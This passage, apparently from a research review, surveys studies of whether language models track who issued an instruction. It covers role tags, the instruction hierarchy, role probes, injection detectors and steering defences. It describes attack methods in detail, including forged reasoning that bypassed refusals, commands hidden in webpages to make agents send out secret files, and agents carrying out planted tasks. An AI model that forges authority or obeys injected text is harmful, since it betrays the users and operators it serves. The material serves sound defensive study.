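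Andreas generated 10,000 documents, each a list of ten propositions by a single unnamed author whose beliefs he knew. Some authors believed the propositions in set A, others believed those in a different set B, and a third type believed everything in both. He trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to predict the text. A linear probe on the activation at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy on new documents. When he set the network's initial activation to the average for A-type documents, 89 per cent of what it generated was A-type, and the rest matched the third type.

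The second result, from steering, is better evidence than the first, from the probe. Suppose that A and B are equally large and do not overlap, and that each token is one proposition. An author of the third type then has about a 1 in 16 chance of drawing the first five propositions from only one set, which makes the document look as if its author believes just that set. Even a perfect reader would misjudge about 2 per cent of documents. A tally of propositions would do equally well, so the text-only floor is also about 98 per cent, and the probe does not exceed it. The steering result shows that the network's output depends on a state that represents the kind of author.

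Two of the studies that Andreas reviews use human-written text. Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single number in its activations predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing it at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the model wrote praise or complaints. Lin, Hilton and Evans asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38 per cent of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20 per cent when it contained conspiracy theories. The second study measured only behaviour, so it is weaker evidence of an internal state.

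Andreas describes such findings as narrow slices of what agents believe and want, and all of them come from models that are now old. They still refute the claim that next-token training can never produce a representation of the writer. They don't show whether it also produces a representation of what the writer is permitted to do, which may be less evident in the text than the writer's mood.

### The likely author and the actual sender

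A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that the company needs to know who sent this particular message, while the formula estimates only who tends to write text like it.

A colleague posing as a payroll officer will use the word "deductions" on purpose. If the impostor is as likely to use it as a real officer, both likelihoods are 0.08, and the word leaves the odds at 50–50. But a model that learned from ordinary documents, in which few people pretend to work in payroll, will still put the probability that the speaker is a payroll officer at 0.89. That estimate is good for the documents it learned from, but dangerous when the message comes from somebody who wants to know Ben's salary.

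Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe an assistant built on a base model as playing a character that the prompt introduces. In their account, the model maintains a distribution over the characters that fit the text so far, and narrows it as the dialogue continues, rather than choosing one character and keeping to it.

They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. Someone asks the assistant to think of an object, questions it for a while, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the person regenerates that last reply, the assistant will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never chosen one.

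Shanahan and colleagues write about the assistant's character, but their account can be extended to the user, whose lines belong to the same script. On that reading, "the payroll officer" is a part in the dialogue, and whoever types the officer's lines plays it. This does not contradict Andreas. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether models explicitly represent characters, and a model could have a detailed internal representation of the officer that fits the script but is wrong about the person typing.

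The newest argument on the sceptical side puts a mathematical limit on what a model can recover from words alone. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, let M be the meaning that a speaker intends, U the utterance, and C the context, which includes who is speaking and what they said earlier. The uncertainty that remains about the meaning after someone has read the utterance has two parts:

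H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first part is ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context, and the second is ambiguity that only the context can resolve. A Mandarin speaker can ask "Do you have chewing gum?" without saying "you". If the sentence alone is equally likely to be about "you" or "I", it leaves one bit of uncertainty. If everyone at the table can see whom the speaker means, the first part is zero and the second is one bit. Cheng and Cotterell prove that a larger sum of the two parts puts a lower limit on how often any decoder can recover the meaning from any representation of the utterance, and that a bigger model or more training text does not raise this limit.

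The test used about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which omit the pronoun. The estimated ceiling on accuracy was about 93 per cent. A crude rule, which copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85 per cent of the time. Probes on the activations of six models did little better than the rule, and none exceeded the ceiling. The gap between 85 and 93 per cent could exist because the models missed something in the wording or because the estimated ceiling is too high, and the experiment doesn't show which.

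Cheng and Cotterell suggest that positive results such as those Andreas collects come from cases in which the wording reveals a lot about the meaning. That fits the evidence, since the wording of an angry review reveals the anger. But their theorem applies less to a deployed assistant than the paper's title might suggest, because they count earlier conversation as context, so the ceiling applies to a model that sees the utterance alone. A system message that gives Ana's department puts part of the context into the text, and they leave limits for that situation to future work. They also measured only what a decoder can recover, not what the models use.

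### Two claims about telling speakers apart

"A language model can't tell who is speaking" combines two claims that call for different evidence.

One claim is that the model does not internally distinguish between speakers, or between an instruction and a quotation. This is an empirical claim about activations, and the training objective does not establish it. The general claim is already false, given what Andreas found in his small network. Whether it holds for permission remains open, and tests like the one with the swapped staff list could settle it.

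The other claim is that the model cannot check whether the speaker is who the text suggests. This is true whenever an impostor could have supplied everything in the input. A human clerk who saw only the same text could not check either. Because the limitation comes from the available evidence, no probe result can refute the claim, and further training does not remove the limitation.

A line that the software adds after login would change the evidence available to the model. But the line reaches the model along the path that Schneier worries about, and it helps only if the model can tell it from a user's imitation. That again depends on the distinctions inside the model.

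## Whether models track which text came from whom

Developers rely on role tags to show a model where text came from. For example, a company's software may add a login line such as "The current user is Ana, payroll", and a colleague may type the same line. The software puts its own line in a system message and the colleague's in a user message, and the colleague can't control either tag. Whether the model distinguishes the two lines depends on how much the tags affect its internal processing.

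### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) noted that models of the time often gave an instruction in an email the same priority as one from the developer. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed training models to prioritise instructions by role, with system ranked highest and tool lowest. OpenAI later added a developer role to the ranking.

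Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that the instructions in role *i* allow, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

Suppose the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN. If a user asks for a reply in Spanish, the permitted replies narrow to Spanish ones that don't contain the PIN. No permitted reply can satisfy a request for the PIN itself, so under the rule that request has no effect.

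This procedure only settles conflicts, so read literally, it lets a model follow an instruction in an email if no higher role forbids it. Wallace and colleagues were stricter and trained their model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing.

The training used two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split up a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and put the parts at different levels. They then trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They report that this improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract its system message by 63 per cent. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training, rose by more than 30 per cent, although the training data contained none.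 The model also refused some harmless requests.

According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), if such training worked perfectly, even a bland system message would stop a retrieved document from taking over an agent.

### Recognising the role or recognising the attack

Better resistance to attacks does not show that a model tracks roles. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that hostile instructions appeared only in the lower-ranked role in both training and testing. A model could therefore learn to recognise attacks without using the role tag.

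Ye and colleagues distinguish role perception from attack memorisation. A model that perceives a webpage as tool output will ignore any command in it, whatever its wording. A model that has memorised attacks will ignore commands that resemble those in its training data, so a new wording may succeed.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models track roles by writing system messages that placed a restriction on an assistant, such as a financial helper that must not recommend particular investments. They then added a sentence lifting the restriction, either to the user's message or to the system message. Only the system message has the authority to lift it, so a model that tracks roles should respond differently in the two cases. GPT-3.5 did so to some extent, refusing 100 per cent of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74 per cent when it was in the system message. After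 fine-tuning on data modelled on those of Wallace and colleagues, the rates were 99.8 and 99.2 per cent respectively, so the training had made the model more cautious and less sensitive to role. The test was small, with 50 prompts and ten replies to each. The training data were also a reconstruction, so OpenAI's own models may behave differently.

Wang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks. Each user message could be read as data or as a request. For example, the system message might tell the model to classify questions as factual, opinion or hypothetical, and the user message might be "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply was "Hypothetical". Resistance to one set of hijacking attacks rose from 4 to 33 per cent.

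But the model had learned shortcuts. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies hardly changed. It followed whichever text contained a familiar kind of task, such as grammar checking. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance to 72 per cent, but the new model relied on position instead, treating the text nearest the beginning as the instruction. Putting a few general sentences before the real task therefore cut its success on one test from 100 per cent to below 50. Changing only the numbers that record each token's position had a similar effect, which is good evidence that distance from the start was responsible.

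### Role probes

Behavioural tests do not show whether a model misreads a role or reads it correctly and ignores the ranking. To find out, Ye and colleagues trained linear probes to identify roles from activations. Ordinary conversations would have been poor training data because a probe could succeed by learning style alone. Text in user tags tends to consist of questions, and text in reasoning tags sounds like analysis.

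Ye and colleagues therefore took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five different tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The probe had to identify the tag from the activations of the passage's tokens alone. Since the passage was the same each time, a classifier using only its wording would be right one time in five. They kept only probes that were highly accurate on new passages. On neutral text, then, the role tag passes the first two of the four tests, because a probe can identify it from activations and does so more accurately than the wording alone would allow.

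Ye and colleagues then applied the probes, which give each token a probability for each role, to a conversation about growing tomatoes that included reasoning by the model, gpt-oss-20b. The reasoning tokens received an average probability of 85 per cent for the reasoning role with the correct tags and 83 per cent without any tags. When they put the whole conversation in user tags, the average was again 85 per cent, and the same tokens received only 2 per cent for the user role. If tags had determined the probes' output, the probability for the reasoning role should have fallen close to zero.

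The researchers repeated the test on four models, using user messages from 200 real conversations. They call the probability of the user role "userness" and the probability of the tool role "toolness". Putting a user's words in tool tags imitates a prompt injection hidden in a retrieved document.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
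| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tags lowered userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, a much smaller effect than that of style. A plausible reason is that tags and style almost always agree in training conversations, so a model can predict well without distinguishing "has user tags" from "sounds like a user".

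Ye and colleagues conclude that models encode tags and style as the same signal. Their results support the slightly weaker claim that the direction their probes found responds to both, since the tag may still be readable along some other direction. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) also reports that cues about a text's source can be decoded, though its revised version withdraws an earlier claim that models recognise forged authority.

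### From role confusion to successful attacks

Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for cases where untrusted text imitates a role and gains that role's authority. They tested this by adding forged reasoning, written in the target model's style, to 313 harmful requests. Without the forgery, six OpenAI models complied with at most 4 per cent of such requests. With it, attacks succeeded about 60 per cent of the time on average. Plainly absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models were not assessing the argument on its merits.

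An auxiliary model then rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the style. The forgeries' success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe's average probability that the forged text had the reasoning role fell from 79 to 29 per cent. Changing only the sentence structure cut the success rate to 26 per cent in that model, and replacing a single characteristic phrase cut it to 42 per cent.

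In the second experiment, gpt-oss-20b acted as an agent and had to summarise webpages in which Ye and colleagues had hidden a command to send out a secret file. They presented the same command in 212 templates: some attributed it to the user in plain words, some imitated the tags of other models, and some gave no source. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest userness and 70 per cent in the group with the highest. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24 per cent of the total but all of the top 5 per cent by userness.

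Some of that result could come from the declaration itself, which a text-only classifier could detect. Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for the declared role, and userness still predicted success. This makes it less likely that the probe merely detected the template's claim. They did not compare the probe with a classifier that used the full wording of each template, so we don't know how well the text alone predicts attacks.

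Models may also recognise system messages partly by their position. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system message at the hundredth token. Their probes assigned the system role a probability of almost 100 per cent for untagged text at the beginning, but only about 5 per cent for the real system message. Even when the system message came first, this probability fell quickly over successive tokens. The probes could not have learned this from their training data, where position was unrelated to role. The finding fits the positional shortcut that Wang and colleagues identified, although Ye and colleagues tested only gpt-oss-20b.

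The same probes partly predicted which instruction would win when a system message and a user message conflicted. On 160 such conflicts, the ratio of the system reading to the user reading gave an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist prompt injection by memorising attacks. They warn that this kind of defence can also harm legitimate users. If a model learns to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious, it will treat the user's own requests the same way. The probes show that tags have little influence on one internal measure of role, but they do not show which cues a model uses when it successfully resists an attack. The memorisation claim is therefore an inference, though Wang and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5 make it more plausible.

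Ye and colleagues used only linear probes, on four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The behaviour of larger models may depend on different internal signals.

### Instruction conflicts in 2025 and 2026

A model can fail to follow the instruction hierarchy without any attack, when two ordinary instructions conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes instruction following, which is whether a model satisfies a given instruction, from instruction hierarchy, which is whose instruction prevails. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, found that six leading models did not consistently put the system message first, even when the conflict was only about formatting. The models favoured certain kinds of constraint regardless of which role they came from.

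Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as replying in JSON or in plain prose. The models followed each constraint more than 94 per cent of the time when nothing conflicted with it. When two constraints conflicted, the models followed the one in the system message between 10 and 96 per cent of the time.

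As a control, Balp-Straffon and colleagues put both constraints in the user message. Moving one of them to the system message made Gemma-4-31B follow it 45 percentage points more often than in the control, but made Llama-3.1-8B follow it 29 points less often. Assistants therefore do not all give system messages priority over user messages, and in some models the system role has the opposite of its intended effect.

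Llama-3.1-8B's activations clearly indicated which of the conflicting instructions it would follow. A probe on the activation just before the reply predicted this with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) of 0.97. A classifier that knew only the constraints and how they were presented reached 0.80. Steering along the average of four probe directions raised compliance with the system message from 13 to 53 per cent, while steering along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised it only to 16 per cent.

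This signal passes the second and third tests, at least for the four conflicts used in the steering experiment. But it indicates which instruction the model will follow. A model could have such a signal without representing who gave either instruction, just as a signal that the model will refuse need not represent why.

A system message usually differs from a user message in position and wording as well as in its tag. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied these separately in tests of 14 open models and scored almost 1.9 million replies. Among replies that followed either of two conflicting instructions, 72 to 95 per cent followed the first when both were in the same message, compared with 23 to 63 per cent when they were in separate messages.

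When a company policy at the beginning of the system message conflicted with later instructions, Qwen 3 models followed the policy in 6 to 17 per cent of cases and Qwen 3.5 models in 12 to 42 per cent. The two gpt-oss models, which received the policy in the developer message, followed it in 63 and 76 per cent. This may be because OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow the instruction hierarchy, but the families also differ in their chat formats and other training.

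In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the policy took precedence less often when Laddha and colleagues put it in the real system message (the developer message in gpt-oss) than when they put the same text, with the same label, at the start of a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model, with or without extended reasoning. They note that the software also puts descriptions of the available tools in the system or developer message, so moving the policy changed its position relative to those descriptions. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, no model showed the drop.

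Models can also treat a difference in language as a sign of a role boundary. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that models followed the higher-ranked instruction an average of 3 percentage points more often when the two instructions were in different languages. The effect appeared in 12 of 13 models. An attacker can choose a message's language as easily as its style, so a model should not depend on this cue.

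Training can still improve behaviour. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with conflicting instructions, rewarding it for obeying the higher-ranked one, while another model searched for wordings that would make it fail. To discourage shortcuts such as refusing whenever a password appears, they included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as failure. Average performance on 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. When human testers adapted their attacks to the model, its resistance rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent.

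The human test is better evidence of general resistance than a fixed list of attacks, because the testers could change tactics after a failure. But it only measures behaviour, so it does not show whether the model had become better at identifying roles or had learned to recognise a wider range of attacks. The training also slightly lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary conversations, from 71 to 66 per cent.

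### Building the distinction into the input

Some researchers think role tags are too weak a signal because they mark only the start and end of a message. They propose marking every token instead. The software tracks which text came from an email, so it can attach this information to each token's vector or position number, where the email's writer cannot change it.

Wang and colleagues' version leaves a gap in the position numbers between the system message and the user message. If the system message ends at position 8, the first user token might have position 521 instead of 9. The model learns to use the gap during fine-tuning. Llama's resistance to attacks designed to extract the system message was 62 per cent with this method, compared with 33 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Its resistance to hijacking attacks rose only from 33 to 37 per cent, and on one other set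 it fell from 90 to 85.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) uses a separate learned vector for each of four privilege levels. It adds the vector for a token's level to the token's own vector before the first layer, so the word "send" enters the model with a different vector in a system message than in a tool result.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees. It divides the numbers in each vector into pairs and turns every pair (*x*, *y*) into (−*y*, *x*). Instruction tokens keep their original vectors. This adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotation means.

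To measure the effect, Zverev and colleagues inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instructions or the data. A model scores well if it carries out the inserted instruction when it appears in the instructions but not when it appears in the data. Across six models, ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning with tags, with little loss of usefulness. The training data contained no attacks, so memorising them cannot explain the improvement. Adding a learned vector, as in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, did not consistently improve the score.

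ASIDE's protection against attacks varied across benchmarks. The success rate of instructions hidden in text documents fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one benchmark, but only from 45 to 36 per cent on another. For attacks typed directly by the user, ASIDE cut the success rate by about 9 percentage points on two benchmarks, by less than 3 on a third, and not at all on a fourth.

Zverev and colleagues also examined the activations, using prompts designed to rule out clues from individual words. In ordinary models, a linear probe could reliably separate instruction tokens from data tokens only after several layers. With ASIDE, the probe separated them perfectly from the beginning, and the distinction stayed clearer in later layers than with the other methods. The result for ordinary models tempers Ye and colleagues' finding by suggesting that information about the distinction is present, even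 though style can dominate a particular reading of role.

The model carried out a hidden instruction almost twice as often when the instruction's tokens were given the unrotated vectors that mark instructions. The wording stayed the same, so this is direct evidence that the rotation affects behaviour.

ASIDE has a narrower use than role tags, however. Zverev and colleagues tested it on single exchanges in which the software already knew what was instruction and what was data. An office assistant has long conversations in which a user's message may contain both a request and a pasted email. The software would have to separate the two before it could mark them correctly. Like a role tag, the mark does not enforce anything by itself.

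### Tags, style and authority

The third test is harder to apply to ordinary role tags than to ASIDE. Ye and colleagues changed the text of an attack and found that the role signal they measured inside the model changed along with the attack's success rate. But rewriting the text changes more than the role signal, so steering the signal while leaving the words alone would be a more direct test. Their results make it likely that role confusion helps attacks succeed, but do not show how much of the effect passes through that signal.

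The evidence is clearer on the fourth test, which requires a signal to stay correct when surface cues mislead. The user reading stays high when a user's words arrive in tool tags, and a plain statement that a command comes from the user can raise it. This is a case of Fodor's disjunction problem. If the signal represents "came from the user", it is often wrong. The simpler description is that it represents "came from the user, or sounds as if it did", which makes it usually right but unsuitable for deciding whose commands to follow.

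Some failures of the instruction hierarchy would occur even with better role tracking. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes one such failure, in which the system message contained a secret code and an order not to reveal it. A user asked for pseudocode describing the system instructions. In its reasoning, the model correctly noted that the reply must not contain the secret code, but it then wrote pseudocode that included it.

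Even a model that tracked roles perfectly could not tell Ana from her colleague by role, since both are users. It would have to tell them apart by the content of the login line, and wording can distort this step too. According to Laddha and colleagues, Geng and colleagues found that phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user message influenced models more than the system role did.

The position of the login line may also matter. If the software inserts it halfway through a long conversation, the system tag may do little to help the model distinguish it from a colleague's imitation, judging by Ye and colleagues' results on gpt-oss-20b. Placing the line at the start would make the model treat it more strongly as system text, but the Qwen models that Laddha and colleagues tested usually followed a later instruction over a conflicting one at the start.

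## Whether models act on what they encode about a command's source

Judging by Ye and colleagues' role probes, a model can represent a command hidden in a webpage much as it represents the user's own words. Other researchers have trained a different kind of probe that detects such commands in a model's activations very reliably, even when the model goes on to obey them. Both findings could be right, in which case a model would encode that a command is suspect and still obey it.

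### Probes for injected commands

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied eight freely downloadable models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest being Kimi-K3. The models worked as agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank account, a messaging workspace, a travel service and an office. While an agent carries out a user's task, a tool may return text containing a planted command, such as one to change the user's password.

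Before each of the agent's turns, Dong and colleagues recorded the activation at a token near the end of the input. They labelled the turn "exposed" if the latest tool result contained a planted command, whether or not the agent obeyed it. They trained linear probes on eight combinations of environment, attack wording and system message, and tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated because Dong and colleagues used the test results to pick each model's best layer.

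The test attacks were also less new than they sound. Two of the four reuse most of a message from the training attacks, written as if from the user, with a request to do something else before the original task. The turns labelled "not exposed" include those before any tool has returned anything, which are easy to tell apart from the rest. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random directions in the activations, which scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on average. A classifier given only the text would be a more informative baseline, since it might also do well.

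Tests on rewritten attacks partly address this worry. Another model rewrote the planted commands until they fooled the agent. One rewrite turned a direct order to send a link into a "pending action" listed among someone's contact details. The probes, which were not retrained, scored 0.999 on such attacks for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B. Dong and colleagues also added an order not to encode any awareness of the attack, and the probes still scored 1.000 and 0.956. But both tests targeted the agent, and neither searched for wordings that would evade the probes.

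The Qwen3-8B probe also worked on other models' transcripts, about as well as those models' own probes did. Dong and colleagues suggest that a small model could therefore monitor a large one whose activations are not public. Because the signal can be detected when Qwen3-8B processes another model's transcript, the result also indicates that the signal concerns what the text contains and need not reveal what the agent was about to do.

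### Shortcuts in the data

Two other studies give reasons for caution about such high scores. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts on 18 datasets. AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher when the training and test examples came from the same datasets than when the test dataset was new. Between 28 and 44 per cent of the most important features were shortcuts tied to particular datasets.

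Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, examined agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. (AUC is another name for AUROC.) Their probe separated steps with an injected command from clean ones almost perfectly, but scored 0.489, no better than guessing, at telling injected commands from scrambled text. It may have detected only that something had been added.

Dong and colleagues respond that the earlier study used only 80 trajectories (records of an agent's complete run). In their own data, the gap between training and test scores narrowed as they added training examples, which suggests that the probe relied less on quirks of particular settings. The narrower gap doesn't rule out a shortcut that works on both sets. For example, planted text usually interrupts the surrounding topic, so a probe that detected interruptions would score well on both. The scrambled-text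 comparison is a better check because scrambled text also interrupts the topic.

### The signal before post-training

Dong and colleagues replayed the same transcripts through the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, as plain text without role tags. The probes scored 0.964 for Qwen3-8B and 0.945 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.976 and 0.934 for the post-trained versions, so post-training made little difference to how well a probe could detect a planted command.

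Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a similar result for source role, meaning whether a piece of text should be treated as an instruction or only as data. In the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B, a probe for source role scored 0.912, and it still scored 0.887 after they removed the part of the activation that identified the channel, such as a tool result or stored memory.

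These results count against the second step of David C's argument, that predicting the next token involves no distinction between instructions and data, because base models do appear to encode something close to that distinction. The experiments don't establish which texts they learned it from. Pre-training data can include conversations with assistants and articles about prompt injection, so a base model may have learned the distinction partly from examples of assistants at work.

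### Recognising the risk and carrying on

Dong and colleagues use "knowledge–action gap" to mean that a model's activations encode a distinction that its behaviour does not reflect. To see where the gap arises, they had GPT-5.4 read Qwen3-8B's reasoning and action in 634 turns where the latest tool result contained a planted command that the probe had detected.

In 47.0 per cent of the turns, the model's reasoning mentioned the risk but no successful defensive response followed. In another 30.9 per cent, the reasoning never mentioned the risk. The model made a defensive judgement and acted safely in only the remaining 22.1 per cent. These percentages do not describe models in general, because the turns came from a single model in two especially difficult settings. They also do not measure how often the attacks succeeded. More than half of the turns from runs in which the attack eventually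 failed had no explicit defence, so attacks often fail for other reasons, such as the agent never getting round to the planted task.

Dong and colleagues then tried to close the gap. When the probe's score exceeded 0.5, software inserted a few first-person sentences at the start of the model's reasoning, stating that the tool content was untrusted and might contain a side task, and that the model must not carry out any task from it. The insertion stayed in use for the next three turns. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

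| Defence | Qwen3-8B: attacks | Qwen3-8B: ordinary tasks | Qwen3.5-27B: attacks | Qwen3.5-27B: ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 65.6% | 34.6% | 92.4% |
| Warning in the system message | 38.8% | 72.2% | 3.4% | 92.4% |
| Reminder after every tool result | 18.2% | 68.0% | 0.1% | 89.0% |
| Inserted reasoning on every turn | 3.6% | 54.3% | 0.0% | 82.4% |
| Inserted reasoning when the probe fires | 2.9% | 69.1% | 0.0% | 89.7% |

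Attack success on Qwen3.5-27B fell from 34.6 per cent to zero, but a plain reminder was almost as effective, reducing it to 0.1 per cent. On Qwen3-8B, the inserted reasoning did much better than the reminder, but it worked about as well when inserted on every turn as when the probe triggered it. The probe was useful mainly because it reduced needless warnings, which interfered with ordinary tasks.

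The defence also does nothing to connect the model's internal signal to its actions. Separate software reads the signal and writes a warning, and the model responds to the warning. This shows that Qwen3-8B can usually resist a planted command if something prompts it to reason about the danger. It does not meet the third test, which requires that changing the signal itself changes the model's behaviour.

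Attacks sometimes succeeded even after the software inserted the warning into the model's reasoning. Dong and colleagues found 108 such cases across 4,260 runs at different probe thresholds. In one, the user wanted the best-rated French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. After the warning, the model identified the original task in its reasoning, compared the restaurants and chose one, but then sent the email that the attacker wanted.

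### Patching source role

Testing directly whether a model uses a signal requires changing the signal. Yu and colleagues did this for source role, after first training a probe to detect it. They put either "Execute this request" or "Summarize this note" before a command such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", with or without quotation marks around the command. In the strictest version, a format that usually appeared with instructions during training appeared with data during testing, so a probe that relied on formatting would have failed. The probe's AUROC was 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.508 for a classifier given only length, position, punctuation and similar features.

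That classifier was not given the words, though, so the comparison rules out formatting as an explanation but not vocabulary. A text-only baseline would have access to "execute" and "summarize", which give the answer away. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues left out one of six sets of phrasings during training, and the probes still scored 0.951 and 0.943 on the omitted set, so the signal is more general than a few memorised words.

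They next found the role direction, which runs from the average activation for data to the average for instructions, and used it for patching. The patching test involved pairs of requests. One asked for the weather in Reykjavik and the other for a sum, and the model had to name the right tool. Let *h* be the activation at the last token of the sum request, *h\** the activation at the same place in the weather request, and *d* the role direction, scaled to a length of one. The patched activation is

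h′ = h + [d · (h\* − h)] d.

The bracketed term is the difference between the two activations along the role direction. The patch moves *h* by that amount along that direction and leaves the rest of *h* unchanged. For comparison, Yu and colleagues also ran the reverse patch, which replaces everything in *h* except its component along the role direction.

In layers 18 to 22 of Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, moving the activation along the role direction switched the model's choice of tool in 82 to 98 per cent of pairs. Replacing the rest of the activation switched it in only 4 to 7 per cent. At the earlier layers tested, from 8 to 16, neither intervention ever switched the tool, although a probe could already read the source role there.

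Both requests in each pair were genuine instructions from the user. If the role direction recorded only whether text was an instruction or data, the two activations would be at nearly the same point along it, and the patch would have had almost no effect. The direction evidently also carries information about which tool the model is going to use. The result therefore does not establish that the model first identifies a command's source and then acts on that information. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the patch tests how sensitive the model is to changes along this direction and does not isolate a difference in role.

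Replacing the whole activation at the last token also had little effect until layer 18, so the late onset is not specific to source role either. When the patch is applied at an earlier layer, information about the request is still available at other tokens, and later layers can collect it from there. The experiment therefore shows where the last token's activation starts to determine the choice of tool, but it is much weaker evidence of when the model starts to use source role.

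### Edits during real attacks

Yu and colleagues also tested the role direction on agents under attack in AgentDojo. An activation's value along this direction predicted whether the agent would obey the planted command, with an AUROC of 0.727 at layer 20 and 0.835 at layer 24. They then edited the layer 20 activation just before the agent's next action, reducing its value along the direction whenever it exceeded the average for harmless prompts. In the messaging environment, attack success went from 34.6 to 33.8 per cent, about the same effect as an edit along a random direction.

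Yu and colleagues did reduce attacks by editing along a different direction, the difference between earlier runs in which the agent had obeyed the planted command and runs in which it had resisted. The edit lowered attack success to 21.2 per cent and hardly affected ordinary tasks. But because this direction reflects the outcome, it may represent what the agent is about to do and have little to do with who asked for it.

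Edits that worked in one channel mostly failed in others. Edits using a direction learned by comparing instructions with data in artificial tool results reduced the success rate of attacks in such results from 85.2 to 15.4 per cent, but had almost no effect on attacks through the messaging environment or the agent's stored memory. Edits using a direction learned by comparing trusted system memory with untrusted retrieved memory reduced the success rate of memory attacks from 62.4 to 18.5 per cent, but did little elsewhere. The readable signal, however, was much the same across channels. A probe for source role scored 0.972 with the information that identified the channel and 0.958 without it.

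Editing a single token also became less reliable as the agent's task grew longer. In runs of three or more steps, 38.6 per cent of attacks succeeded when Yu and colleagues edited layer 20, but 84.1 per cent succeeded when they edited layer 24. Editing the whole tool result at layer 24 restored most of the protection, so later layers had probably recovered the command from tokens that the single-token edit left unchanged.

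### Signals for presence and signals for success

If a model can register an attack without resisting it, a detector may track either the attack's presence or its influence on the model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares five internal detectors with this distinction in mind. Gupta and Tembey both work for Operant AI, an AI security company, so they have a professional interest in the subject, although they don't present any of the five detectors as the company's own.

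They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and separated the successful attacks from the failed ones. They then measured how well each detector distinguished each group from the same 1,000 harmless prompts. PIShield is a linear probe for injected text. The J-lens converts activations into words the model might be about to use, and a probe then looks for words such as "fake" and "injection". Attention Tracker measures how much the last token draws on the untrusted text compared with the user's task. The other two detectors adapt the probes of Dong and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues. Each pair of figures gives the AUROC for successful attacks, then for failed ones.

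| Detector | What it learned from | What it reads | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
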